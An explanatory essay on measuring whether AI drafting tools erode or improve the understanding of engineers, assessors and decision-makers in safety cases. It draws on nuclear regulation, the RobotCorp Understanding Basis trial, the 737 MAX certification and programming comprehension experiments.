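# Evaluating how AI tools change what engineers and assessors understand

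## What is being evaluated, and why correct output does not settle it

Engineers who build aircraft controls, reactors and other critical systems now use AI tools to draft code, hazard analyses and the arguments that a system is safe. Developers and buyers usually judge such a tool by its efficacy, meaning whether the draft is correct and complete, and how much faster and cheaper the tool made the work. A smaller body of work proposes measuring whether the people who use or review the draft still understand the system, the evidence and the remaining risk. Most of the work that concerns safety dates from 2026. The change a tool causes in that understanding, for better or worse, is its epistemic effect. Researchers have yet to test most of the proposals specific to safety assurance. The experiments come mainly from programming and education, and how well their results apply to safety assurance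 is an open question.

Suppose two teams submit identical hazard tables for an autopilot. Both list uncommanded pitch down, its causes, its severity, and the requirement that guards against it. One team spent three weeks reasoning its way to the table, while the other generated it with an AI tool in an afternoon and changed a few phrases.

An independent engineer who checks the table can confirm that the hazards are real, that the severity ratings follow the standard and that each row points to a requirement that exists. With a list from earlier aircraft, she can also look for missing rows. Both teams produced the same table, so her verdict must be the same for both. She cannot tell from the table whether anyone on either team could explain why a single faulty sensor is tolerable in one row and intolerable in another, which causes they considered and dropped, or which rows they would reopen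 if the supplier changed the sensor. She would have to ask them. The hours each team spent are not a reliable guide either, because the slower team may have copied half its rows from the last project, and someone who carefully edits a generated table may end up knowing more than someone who sat through three weeks of meetings.

### What an assurance case is for

A hazard table usually feeds into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. It starts with a top-level claim, for example that the autopilot is acceptably safe on a particular aircraft. The writers break that claim down by hazard, subsystem or operating condition until each piece is small enough for a test report or an analysis to support it. A defeater is a specific doubt that,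 if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument, such as "The test rig never reproduced icing."

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) places the assurance case at the end of a longer process. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards and write safety requirements. In requirements validation, they check that those requirements deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work and verify that the specification and the implementation meet the safety requirements. The assurance case is the argument that all this was sufficient, and it supports the decision whether to allow the system into service.

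In the British nuclear industry, the dutyholder, normally the company with the site licence, owns the case and is responsible for it, even where contractors supply much of the analysis. Assessors judge the case independently of its developers. Some assessors are inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), who sample cases rather than assessing every one, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). Directors and senior managers use the case to make decisions about risk, and ONR uses it to decide what to permit.

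Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues from ONR's principles that the purpose of a case has always been to demonstrate and communicate understanding. The wording of the principles largely supports him. Fundamental principle FP.4 requires dutyholders to show "effective understanding and control of the hazards" at their sites through systematic safety assessment. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), describes safety cases as the way dutyholders demonstrate that understanding.

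FP.4 puts the duty on an organisation and does not specify what an individual director or assessor must understand. Bloomfield openly generalises it to people. In his version, anyone who decides about a risk and answers for the outcome needs to know enough about that risk to decide soundly. Other passages from the regulator partly support this. ONR expects a licensee to keep a "design authority", a group of experts with a detailed and current understanding of the facilities and their safety cases. It also expects an "intelligent customer" capability, so that using contractors does not weaken the company's control of safety, and the 2023 guide extends this to any information from another party that bears on a safety case. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* requires the licensee to be able to show sufficient knowledge of the plant design and the safety case.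 Although an AI tool is not a contractor, a company that cannot explain an AI-generated analysis is in much the same position as one that cannot explain an analysis it bought.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps FP.4's demand for effective understanding and adds a passage on AI. Where someone has used AI to generate parts of a safety case, the owner should oversee its use closely enough to be sure that the input suits its purpose, and should tell the reader where AI had a substantial influence. These expectations concern only the input and its disclosure, so an owner could meet them with a good checking procedure and still struggle to show the understanding that FP.4 demands.

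### Two questions that can pull apart

Bloomfield separates two questions about any automation in this work. The first is efficacy, or how much the tool improves the creation, upkeep and review of the documents that support a decision. The second is what he calls epistemic quality, or how well those documents support real understanding of hazards, assumptions, uncertainties and trade-offs. A process may become more efficient while producing less understanding, or understanding that relies more on text that merely reads well.

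Bloomfield's earlier talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), suggests why. It starts from the difficulty of writing a case. Sometimes the struggle helps people produce a good case, because they come to understand the system by working out the argument, and sometimes they produce a good case despite a struggle with unwieldy documents that taught them nothing. An ideal tool would remove only the useless effort. Most tools have no way to separate the two kinds, and a measurement of hours saved counts both.

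One experiment in that talk shows how the two questions lead to different readings of the same result. Bloomfield had a language model, Gemini Pro, translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form of subject, verb and object, then back into English to compare with the originals. About 35% matched directly and another 52% kept their meaning. In the remaining 13%, the meaning had changed or was missing; one claim about "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". As a test of efficacy, this gives a success rate of roughly 87% and a list of things to fix. For understanding, the failures may be more interesting. Bloomfield suggests that a claim that is hard to formalise may be complex and need attention, so a tool that flagged such claims could teach its users something, whereas one that simplified them without flagging them would hide the difficulty.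 The comparison could also miss an error if the model misread a claim at the outset and then translated its own misreading faithfully.

Epistemic debt is the gap that forms when working output grows faster than its makers' understanding of it. Bloomfield takes the term from research on novice programmers who used AI assistance, and notes that the evidence comes from programming rather than from the disciplines that assure critical systems. Software writers also call it cognitive debt or comprehension debt. The gap may go unnoticed until someone has to correct or change the system. People are poor judges of its size because of what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, a tendency to think one understands a mechanism until asked to explain its steps.

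Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who describes understanding as grasp in *True Enough* (2017). A person who grasps a topic can use what she knows about it, not just repeat the text. In engineering terms, she can reason from it, explain it, predict with it, challenge it and revise it. An engineer who grasps the pitch-down row of the hazard table can say what the aircraft would do if two sensors disagreed and which test result would make her withdraw the row.

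Elgin also pictures understanding as a fabric of commitments that support one another, so an engineer who gets a new failure rate for the sensor should revisit every row that relied on the old one. She also holds that useful models are seldom true in every detail. A hazard analysis omits some things and simplifies others, and Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" when the distortion brings out what matters. This makes it hard to settle the matter by checking rows for literal truth, because a row may be a deliberate simplification that is sound within limits that are not written in the table, and somebody has to know those limits.

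For Elgin, too, coherence alone is not enough. Evidence must tie the account to the world, and a test result does this only when the test has the features it represents. The account must also stay open to revision when new evidence does not fit it.

Grasp in this sense shows in what people can do, so it may be testable. Bloomfield calls his work preliminary and says practical ways to demonstrate grasp still need to be developed. He does propose two documents, an Understanding Basis and a Personal Understanding Statement, in which people would set out and defend what they understand.

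### A synthesis tool and five defeaters

Bloomfield develops his scheme using a research tool called the Synthesis Assistant, built within Clarissa, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. The tool assembles assurance cases by applying logical rules. Its user supplies a top-level claim, a description of the system's structure, the available evidence, possible defeaters and a set of "theories", which are reusable, formally stated rules for breaking a claim down. One example from Bloomfield's talk splits the claim that a system meets its requirements into one claim about the functional requirements and another about the rest.

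The expected benefits mostly concern efficacy. The tool should reduce construction errors, make production faster and cheaper, and cut needless variation between cases, which should make them easier to review. The developers also hope to use it to discover design options and show trade-offs. These expectations rest on the hypothesis that if a machine produces the structure, reviewers can concentrate on whether each theory is valid and relevant and whether the tools deserve trust, and can treat the rest as "knitting". Bloomfield also supposes that automatic checks for unused evidence will help, and that generating every case that satisfies some constraint will let engineers compare alternatives.

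He arranges these expectations in a hypothesis tree, which breaks a claimed benefit into the smaller claims it depends on. An evaluator can then challenge each branch separately, as a reviewer challenges the claims in an assurance case. Bloomfield used the tree to brainstorm defeaters for the automation itself and reports five as the most important. The right-hand column below adds what checking the finished document would reveal about each.

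| Defeater | What would be true | What checking the document would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Generated structures look plausible but are wrong, and reviewers have trouble spotting the errors | The errors, if the checker has some independent basis for judging |
| Scarce theories | Nobody has written reusable theories for the domain, so synthesis saves no effort | Nothing; the problem appears in time and cost |
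| Opaque theories | Validating a theory takes as much understanding as reviewing the whole case | Nothing, if the case happens to be correct |
| Degraded review discussion | Reviewers meet a ready-made argument, and the challenge and unexpected insight of a review fall away | Nothing |
| Loss of contact with operations | The case hangs together but has come adrift from the operational realities that give it meaning | Little, unless the checker also looks at the system in use |

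Opaque theories would weaken the hypothesis about reviewers the most. Reviewers are supposed to save effort by reading a few theories instead of a large case, but that saving disappears if only a logician can tell whether a theory holds for the plant in question.

Degraded discussion is harder to define. According to a note beside the tree in the 2025 talk, editorial issues can lead to "Eureka moments". For example, a reviewer complains that a claim is badly worded, the author tries to reword it, and both discover that they disagree about what the system does. A generated case with clean prose gives reviewers less to complain about. According to the same slide, there are no studies of review as a social and technical activity, so this defeater rests on professional experience and, like the other four so far, comes from brainstorming. Bloomfield concludes only that a tool that speeds up production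 while eroding the reviewer's ability to challenge the argument "might be a net loss, even if the artefact is formally correct".

### What evaluators have measured so far

NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman looked for the science behind proposals to use large language models in assurance cases. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they found 14 works. Seven proposed using the models to generate arguments or parts of them, six to generate defeaters, and four to turn parts of an argument into formal logic, with some overlap. Only eight described a study of efficacy, and the studies took three forms.

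In knowledge checks, researchers asked the model about the notation. One group asked 13 knowledge questions, such as how many elements a goal structure has, and six that called for a small piece of argument, such as a sample goal with two sub-goals. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in online manuals, so a good score may show only that the model learned what the manuals say.

Six works used replication checks, which compare the model's output with something people wrote. One group took 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, asked a model for defeaters and had human assessors rate each as a complete, partial or absent match with the human-written ones. It reported that the model had completely identified more than half. Studies of the third kind compared models or ways of prompting them, generally using the same sort of matching.

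Graydon and Lehman find these replication checks weak even as tests of efficacy. The examples came from papers published before the models' training cut-off, so a model may have been reproducing text from its training data. They were small academic examples, far from what a real certification requires, and nobody had shown that they were good examples to copy. In their view, the studies had not demonstrated efficacy, and there was no evidence of an ability that extends to a full safety argument in any domain.

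The matching experiment does not measure what readers understand. It compares one text with another, and the only people involved are the raters who score the overlap. The score would be the same whether a reviewer understood the argument completely or had never opened it. Even a perfect match would reproduce only the fragment, not whatever its human author learned by writing it. Stronger models than those of 2025 would probably score better on all three kinds of test, but higher scores would still not show whether a reader understood the argument.

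An experiment that counted how many generated defeaters working engineers adopted would come closer to measuring understanding, since it would at least involve readers. But the adoption rate would still describe the defeaters, and would not show whether the engineers understood the argument better afterwards. An engineer may adopt a defeater because she understands the problem it raises or because it sounds sensible.

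Graydon and Lehman approach this gap from safety engineering. They say that people remain part of the system that produces an argument, but that a tool changes their role from writing to overseeing. They write, "Supervision is a different task; we don't know how well humans do it." They go through the safety process and raise 14 questions about the effects of such tools, including whether people will still notice counterevidence and whether they will seek more evidence when they need it. They also ask what the tool should be compared with. One option is unaided writing. Another is a checklist of common defeater patterns, which might help engineers as much as the tool does if the model has merely learned those patterns.

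If understanding were measured, the results could well favour the tools. Bloomfield used ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to look for defeaters in a published project report. His hypothesis was that searching for defeaters builds understanding and that software can act as a colleague in the search. He found the dialogue useful because refining the prompts helped with clarity, and the two models disagreed about scope in ways that brought out different assumptions. Neither produced the defeater he judged most important, although they did find the class it belonged to. He also noted that the search was "somewhat addictive", that it could displace actual thinking, and that a long list of possible defeaters can obscure the few that matter. These are one expert's impressions of his own use, and nobody was tested before or after, but they are a good reason to choose measures that can detect a gain in understanding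 as well as a loss.

### When a correct artefact may be enough

There is a reasonable case for not testing what readers understand. Engineers rely every day on compilers they could not explain. If an independent party has verified that an artefact is correct, and the decision depends only on its correctness, then testing the reader's understanding takes effort without improving safety. Civil aviation gives this view some support. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the methods are quite elementary, mainly code review, static analysis and testing. Good design can also reduce what anyone has to understand. A protection system that keeps a reactor's pressure and temperature within safe limits gives assurance without detailed sensing of the core. Regulators such as ONR also already ask for less analysis where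 the hazard is low.

Bloomfield accepts much of this. He says that software with a mathematical proof of correctness would bring "a massive change in our confidence". But he replies that a proof holds for a model, and someone still has to judge whether the model applies to the system as people will use it, how much doubt remains about the way the engineers stated the properties, and whether the tools in the chain can be trusted. The aviation record also supports his view. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, where people decide whether the requirements deal with the hazards, and to the steps that feed it. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor had not been addressed. Verifying the software against its requirements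 would not have exposed this problem, because the requirements themselves were flawed.

The other part of the reply is that whoever accepts the residual risk is accountable for it. Under ONR's principles, the licensee cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety. An independent check gives a director a reason to rely on the document, but the check alone does not ensure that she understands what she is accepting or when she should change her mind.

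So the objection holds for some decisions. If a tool converts a case from one notation to another, and a second program can confirm that nothing changed, correctness probably settles the matter and testing anyone's understanding would waste money. But checking whether the autopilot's hazard table has the right rows depends on someone's understanding of the aircraft. If both authors and assessors have let that understanding lapse, the check gives less assurance than it appears to.

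An evaluator who takes on the harder kind of decision starts by stating who must understand what, and how well. She then picks the tests: questions with an answer key, explanation and prediction tasks, sessions in which people look for planted errors, a check for hazards that reviewers have stopped considering (Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow), and work with the assistant taken away. She designs a comparison that measures the effect on understanding separately from the effect on the work product, and uses both results to decide what should happen to the tool.

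## Deciding who must understand what, and how well

An evaluator has to specify who understands which parts of a system, and what they need the understanding for. Without those details, no test could refute a claim such as "the team understands the autopilot." She might instead say that the head of certification understands the hazard table well enough to approve the first test flight, and then list what he would have to do to show it.

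The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already does something similar for the people who run reactors. Its catalogues list what operators should know and be able to do, rate each item's importance to safety, and form the basis for licensing exams. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* sets the criteria for preparing the written exams and operating tests. In Britain, ONR describes competent people as those who have "formally demonstrated" an appropriate level of knowledge and skill. A catalogue is worth the effort when many people do the same job on similar plants for years. A director who decides once whether to accept a new system has no such catalogue, so somebody has to write a short one for that decision.

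In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out a provisional method for specifying who must understand what, and how well. They developed it for decisions about deploying frontier AI (the most capable models), but say that any safety-critical system raises the same problem.

### The Understanding Basis and the Personal Understanding Statement

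The method uses the two documents that Bloomfield proposed. One of them, the Understanding Basis, is a structured argument that the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. A domain expert writes it, starting from a safety case in the style of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for building assurance cases and searching them for defeaters.

The expert then adds checks that an ordinary safety case often leaves implicit. Is the argument still coherent after people have attacked it? What evidence connects it to the real system, and where did that evidence come from? Which simplifications does it use, and is each one true enough for this decision? How does the case compare with outside sources, and can its author explain the differences? Other prompts are meant to catch a case that is too coherent, for example because its authors drew the system's boundary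 so narrowly that they excluded inconvenient facts.

The decision-maker writes the Personal Understanding Statement. Its top-level claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. The statement is structured as a small assurance case, so others can challenge it as they would a claim about the system. Both documents are necessary because the person who signs a safety case may lack much of the understanding it contains.

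If work on the statement shows that the decision-maker doesn't understand something important, the expert may have to revise the Basis. If the expert doesn't revise it, the decision-maker can rely on someone else's understanding and record why, or withhold the decision. The final verdict is that her understanding is sufficient, sufficient subject to reservations, or insufficient.

### Four objects and five capabilities

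Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people in places such as car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants the company to write robot software with an AI coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The decision was originally whether to deploy the agent, but by the end of the trial it had narrowed to whether to keep investing in safety controls and evidence, which the head of product development decides at a project review.

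The decision-maker has to understand four things, which the method calls objects. The first is the safety justification, which consists of the safety case and the analyses that support it. The second is the system in context, which the justification is about. At RobotCorp, this means the coding agent, the process that turns its code into products, the robots that run the code and the people working beside them. The third is the decision itself, including its purpose, its effects and the consequences if it is wrong. The fourth is the choice of decision frame, meaning why the company is making this decision and not another. RobotCorp wants more productive programmers, which it could also pursue by training them, outsourcing some of the work or buying tools that do not use AI.

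Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of frame as a gate, meaning that good results on the other three objects cannot make up for a failure on this one. A decision-maker could understand those three perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

For each object, the decision-maker has to show the five capabilities that make up grasp: reasoning, explaining, predicting, challenging and revising. For example, she shows that she can revise the safety justification by saying how the case would have to change to support the decision, and whether that change is feasible. With four objects, this gives a matrix of 20 cells.

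The fullest row in the RobotCorp trial is the system in context, with two tests for each capability. The table gives one of each.

| Capability | What the decision-maker does | Pass mark | Who marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Rebuilds, with the safety case closed, the routes by which the agent could cause harm, and derives the scope and harm threshold of the top-level claim | Matches the case; she records anything she missed as a gap and defends anything extra as a new defeater | Domain expert |
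| Explain | Explains the system to a colleague without notes, then takes 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can restate the hazards and controls, and she never falls back on "the case says so" | The colleague |
| Predict | Says how the hazards and claims would shift under six changes that the expert has kept hidden, such as halving the capacity for human oversight | At least five answers are correct or well reasoned | Domain expert |
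| Challenge | Spends 90 minutes applying a set of guidewords to the system, without automated help | At least two new and credible defeaters | Domain expert |
| Revise | States what evidence would reverse her recommendation, in either direction | Each condition is concrete, measurable and relevant to an important claim | Domain expert |

Passing these tasks without understanding the safety case is much harder than signing a form. Someone who had only memorised the case would probably struggle with the questions and the hidden changes.

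Barrett and colleagues want these tests to separate understanding of the system from fluency with the document, but the reasoning test is weaker than it looks because the expert marks the answer against the document. Suppose an AI tool drafted the case and left out a route to harm. A decision-maker who missed the same route would match the case and pass, while one who found it would have to defend the finding, possibly to the expert who had approved the draft. The allowance for new defeaters helps only if the expert is willing to accept that the case is wrong.

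### Direct grasp, warranted deference and the register of gaps

No decision-maker can reconstruct every part of a large safety case, and the method does not require it. For each part, she states whether she relies on direct grasp or warranted deference. Direct grasp means that she can reconstruct, explain and defend the part herself. Warranted deference means that she knows what the part does in the case and has stated grounds for trusting the grasp of the people who produced it. For instance, she may be unable to reconstruct a particular evaluation of the agent but still be able to say what would follow if its result were wrong. Barrett and colleagues consider such deference defensible, as long as she shows which parts she grasps directly and which she does not.

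She also keeps a register of what she does not grasp. For each entry, she judges how far she grasps the item (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether her decision depends on grasping it. If it does not, she records the gap and moves on. If it does, the gap is a defeater of her claim to understand, and she must close it, defer with good grounds or not decide.

One harmless gap in the RobotCorp register is the internal architecture of Gemini 2.5. The team member playing the decision-maker understood only the model's role, and judged that the decision depended only on what the model produced. This is reasonable when the main safeguards check the code and limit what the robots can do, whatever produced the code. The gap might become serious if the case came to rely on a claim about how the model works inside. The entry is also hedged with "IIUC" ("if I understand correctly").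 A person has to know something about what she doesn't understand to judge that the gap is harmless, and she may be wrong about that too.

A different entry should have stopped the decision. The top-level claim of RobotCorp's safety case includes a probability of 1 in 10,000. The team member responsible for the decision object wrote that they did not understand at all how this figure was derived, and that the decision depended on it. The case contained no derivation, as the team noted in its own list of defeaters, where it added that nobody had assessed how confident to be in the number. Studying the case further would therefore not have helped, and neither would deferring to its authors, who had no derivation either. Someone had to derive the figure or replace it before the head of product development could properly rely on it.

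The answer to the second question also depends on the decision. Another team member was unsure whether RobotCorp could find and recall defective code after its robots had shipped. The register marks this gap as harmless for the investment decision but important at deployment. An evaluator who reuses a register after the decision has changed may therefore carry over judgements that no longer hold.

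The statement can include doubts that are not yet specific enough for the register. The team member who took the safety justification found its completeness suspicious, and warned that a tidy argument may leave readers feeling that they understand it before they really do. Barrett and colleagues treat such unease as a reason to search for an unexamined assumption or a missing fact. If the doubt remains after the search, it becomes a defeater.

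### What the RobotCorp trial tested

Four people carried out the trial over 12 weeks, with support from a research lead and the method's developer. Their backgrounds included safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy. They took turns playing the domain expert and the decision-maker. They also wrote the safety case, the extra analyses and the tests, but nobody took the tests.

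The trial is fairly good evidence that people can apply the method on paper. The team wrote 33 tests, with at least one in 19 of the 20 cells. According to the summary of the work, there are tests for every capability, but the entry for revising the safety justification reads "Test not yet developed". No one produced a complete Personal Understanding Statement either. Each member took one of the four objects, although Barrett and colleagues say that a real decision-maker would need to show that they understand all four together.

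Writing the statements also exposed gaps in the team members' understanding, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis themselves. The registers for the safety justification and the decision together list six gaps on which the decision depended, including the missing derivation. For each gap, the resolution column gives the general options (resolve, defer or do not decide) without choosing one. By the method's own rules, RobotCorp was not ready to decide. The register for the choice of frame is empty, and only a test could show whether its author understood everything or did not look hard enough.

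Barrett and colleagues put most weight on a broader result, that looking for sufficient understanding changed the engineering. It led the team to narrow the use of the agent, redraw the system and replace the decision to deploy with the decision to invest. Comparing the case with guidance on human insiders who turn against their employer also showed them that the case did not cover whether the AI might influence employees or help a malicious one. These discoveries were useful, but the team had no comparison group, and a good conventional review given the same 12 weeks might have made them too.

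The trial provides no evidence that the tests measure understanding. Nobody knows whether people who understand RobotCorp's system would pass them, or whether people who have only read the safety case would fail. The pass mark of five correct predictions out of six is plausible, but it isn't based on data.

Some of the marking arrangements would also have to change before anyone could rely on the scores. The person tested would mark five of the 33 tests, and the project group would mark another eight by consensus. In one of the self-marked tests, the decision-maker says what she would do if she learned that the technical team had never properly understood a risk she had accepted on its word. She would therefore be grading her own answer on a direct test of misplaced trust. Many of the tests on the decision and its frame also require only a short written text, which the decision-maker could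 get from a chatbot unless somebody supervised the writing.

### Chains, teams and large cases

Barrett and colleagues leave open how far deference can extend. A chief executive may defer to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Each person who defers has to judge whether the next one understands. If each judgement is right nine times in ten, and the mistakes are independent, all three judgements are right only about 73% of the time. In practice the mistakes may well be related, because everyone in the chain may have read the same confidently worded summary.

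ONR has a partial answer for licensees that hire contractors to write a safety case. The licensee must check that the contractor is qualified, uses a suitable method and works from the correct data and assumptions. It must also know enough to understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it and lead the presentation of the argument, though it need not be able to carry out the detailed analysis itself. Under these rules, hiring experts is not sufficient justification for relying on their work. An evaluator could turn each expectation into a question for the person who defers.

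The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly deference can fail without such knowledge. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had left many decisions to Boeing. An international review panel, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, found that the FAA could not make an independent assessment because it had "inadequate awareness" of the MCAS flight-control software and limited involvement, though the amount of delegation did not in itself compromise safety. By the panel's account, the FAA lacked a grasp of what MCAS did and why it mattered, which is the minimum that warranted deference requires.

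A sound warrant can also go out of date. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chair describes how MCAS went from relatively benign to much more aggressive after engineers adapted software meant for one flight condition to another. He asks whether poor communication was partly responsible for the failure to address the consequences. An engineer who had good reason to trust the early design needed a new reason once it changed, so a warrant should name the version it covers.

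Deference is harder still when an AI tool has written the part in question. A warrant gives grounds for trusting someone's understanding, but if the safety engineer at the end of the chain accepted the tool's analysis without working through it, there may be nobody whose understanding the others can trust. The tool's record on similar analyses might justify relying on its output, but that is evidence of efficacy, and the chief executive could not learn from it who could explain the analysis if the system changed. Sometimes there is no expert to defer to. The RobotCorp team notes that deference could not settle its doubts about one new control, because nobody had any established practice with it.

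ONR accepts that a licensee's ability to judge contractors' work will usually rest with several people, which is sensible because no one knows everything about a reactor. But if every cell of the matrix has a different name in it, there may still be nobody who understands how the parts affect one another. The 737 MAX panel found that the rules for certifying changes to an existing aircraft worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects or with how systems worked together. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports the panel's finding that Boeing had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and that "extensive and fragmented documentation" had added to the difficulty. Bloomfield left distributed understanding to later work. Until there is a better answer, an evaluator can at least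 name someone responsible for understanding how the parts interact and test that person on it.

The remaining objection is that testing takes too much time and effort. RobotCorp's team wrote 33 tests for one decision about one tool, using a draft safety case with little evidence. A real aircraft or reactor involves many more decisions and people, and a week of tests would leave a director less time to look at the plant. Barrett and colleagues recommend doing only as much at each stage as the decision requires, and abandoning a line of argument once a serious defeater is found. ONR similarly lets a licensee vary its oversight of contractors according to the safety significance of their work.

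An evaluator could reduce the burden further by asking the register's second question first and testing only the items on which the decision depends. Someone other than the decision-maker should choose those items, because people are poorly placed to judge the importance of things they do not understand. The NRC's catalogues provide this safeguard for reactor operators, because the items are rated before any candidate takes the exam.

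### What to write down before testing

The evaluator should record her choices before anyone sees a result, or she may be tempted to adjust them to suit the people or the tool. For the autopilot's hazard table, she would start with the roles and the decision. The engineer who edits the generated table must understand it well enough to revise it when the design changes. The independent assessor mainly needs to understand it well enough to challenge it. The head of certification has to know what he is accepting by approving a test flight, and why a test flight is the right next step.

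The evaluator would then choose what each role must understand and how deeply. She might require the assessor to understand the row on uncommanded pitch down directly, but let the assessor defer to the supplier on the sensor's failure rate. If so, she would write down why the supplier's figure deserves trust and what the assessor must still be able to do, such as identify which rows would change if the true rate were ten times higher.

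The evaluator should next set the pass marks and decide who awards them. The marker should not be the person tested, and preferably not the author of the table. The evaluator should also decide which failures a good score elsewhere cannot offset. An assessor who explains the table well but cannot say what a single faulty sensor would do has probably failed, whatever her average. To help set the marks, the evaluator could run a small trial with some engineers who know the autopilot well and some readers who have seen only the table. If both groups score the same, the test does not measure understanding of the autopilot.

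The answer key matters most when an AI tool wrote the document. Whoever writes the key should use the autopilot's design data, simulator runs with a faulty sensor, the supplier's test results and incident records from earlier aircraft, without looking at the generated table. If the key and the table disagree, the evaluator investigates, and a reader who spotted an error in the table gains marks. One of the RobotCorp tests already works this way. The decision-maker writes down a prediction before learning the result of each simulated attack, and the marker compares the prediction with that result rather than with the safety case.

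An evaluator cannot write a complete answer key for every system. Barrett and colleagues distinguish systems by how far people can observe and test them. If a system exists and engineers can test it thoroughly, she can check answers against it. If it operates in too open an environment for thorough testing, she can check only some answers. If nobody has built the system yet but its design resembles earlier ones, as RobotCorp's does, she has to judge the reasoning against precedent and established theory. If the system is unlike any before it, she can rely only on other experts' review of the reasoning. She should therefore record whether each answer in the key comes from a measurement, a calculation or an expert's judgement. Two experts should separately write each answer that depends on judgement, because if they disagree, a candidate whose answer differs from the key may not be wrong.

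## Testing comprehension with questions

A comprehension test is a set of questions about a system or document, marked against an answer key. It takes from a few minutes to half an hour and produces a score, so an evaluator can compare people who worked with an AI tool with people who worked without it. Programming researchers have used such tests for decades, but nearly always on code that someone else wrote. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reviews 95 earlier experiments and finds none that measured how well people understood their own code. This omission was reasonable when people had to think through a program to write it.

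### Five kinds of question

Recall questions check whether a person remembers what is in the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) showed students two pieces of code that did the same thing and asked which one was in the website they had just built. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) asked students to reproduce a line of their own program. Someone who remembers nothing probably paid little attention, but a person can remember a line without knowing what it does.

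Purpose questions ask what a part is for. Tracing questions give a starting condition and ask what the system will do, step by step. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) calls this tracing "mental execution" and tests it alongside three other aspects of comprehension.

Consequence questions ask what effect a change would have. For example, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students how a web application would behave if someone removed a particular block of code.

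Transfer questions require people to apply what they have learned to a new case. The closest example is the quiz in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which covered the ideas behind a programming library. Developers had to apply those ideas to code they had not written.

Tracing, consequence and transfer questions come closest to measuring understanding, because the document usually doesn't contain the answer. A total score can hide a weakness on these questions. One of Qiao's participants wrote code that passed 9 of 13 automated tests, but scored 0 out of 4 on the questions about removing code. Evaluators should therefore report a separate score for each kind of question.

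### Writing, piloting and marking the test

When people answer questions about their own work, each person needs a different test. Balepur and colleagues wrote question templates and had a language model fill them in from each student's code. The model also wrote the wrong options, so the right answer might have stood out by its style. To check, they gave 12 questions to two students who had not seen the code. The students got 38% right, where guessing would have given 50%, so the wording was not giving the answers away. This check takes little effort and is worth repeating for any multiple-choice test, especially when an AI tool wrote both the document and the questions. Qiao and colleagues deducted points for wrong selections so that nobody could score well by ticking every box.

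Shen and Tamkin wrote five versions of their quiz and ran four pilot studies with 186 people in total. They checked that each question had a suitable average score and that people who did well overall tended to get it right. A question that everyone answers correctly cannot separate two groups, and one that strong candidates get wrong more often than weak ones may have a faulty answer key. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A stricter warning in the second only reduced this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record screens. Recordings from the third pilot showed people scrolling between questions because the code in one helped them guess another, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz across several pages.

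Marking open questions takes human judgement, and a marker who knows which answers came from the AI group may mark them more harshly or more leniently. Bergh and Vassar had three people mark every answer without knowing which group it came from. The markers' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Shen and Tamkin registered their marking scheme before the experiment, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

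The evaluator also has to decide when people take the test and whether they can see the work while they answer. A test straight after the task shows what they understood when they finished, and a second one some days later shows how much they kept. Bergh and Vassar took the programs away. White and colleagues left the code on the screen but allowed only two to three minutes, so people had to rely mostly on their earlier reading. An assessor normally has the hazard analysis in front of her, so a test with the document open is closer to her job. Recall questions are pointless in an open-document test because she can look up the answers, but she still has to work out what a change would do.

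### What the experiments found

Five recent experiments used such tests on people working with AI. The intervals for the first two are calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | Who did what | Comprehension score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers learned a new library, with or without a chat assistant | 4.15 points lower out of 27 with AI | p = 0.010; 95% interval about 1 to 7 points |
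| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students wrote three short programs with ChatGPT or ordinary web search | 41% with ChatGPT, 53% without | p = 0.010; 95% interval about 3 to 21 percentage points |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students built a website with a coding agent or a restricted chatbot | More than 0.8 standard deviations lower with the agent | p < 0.002 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students added features to existing code, first without and then with GitHub Copilot | 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot, 7.86 without | p = 0.59 |
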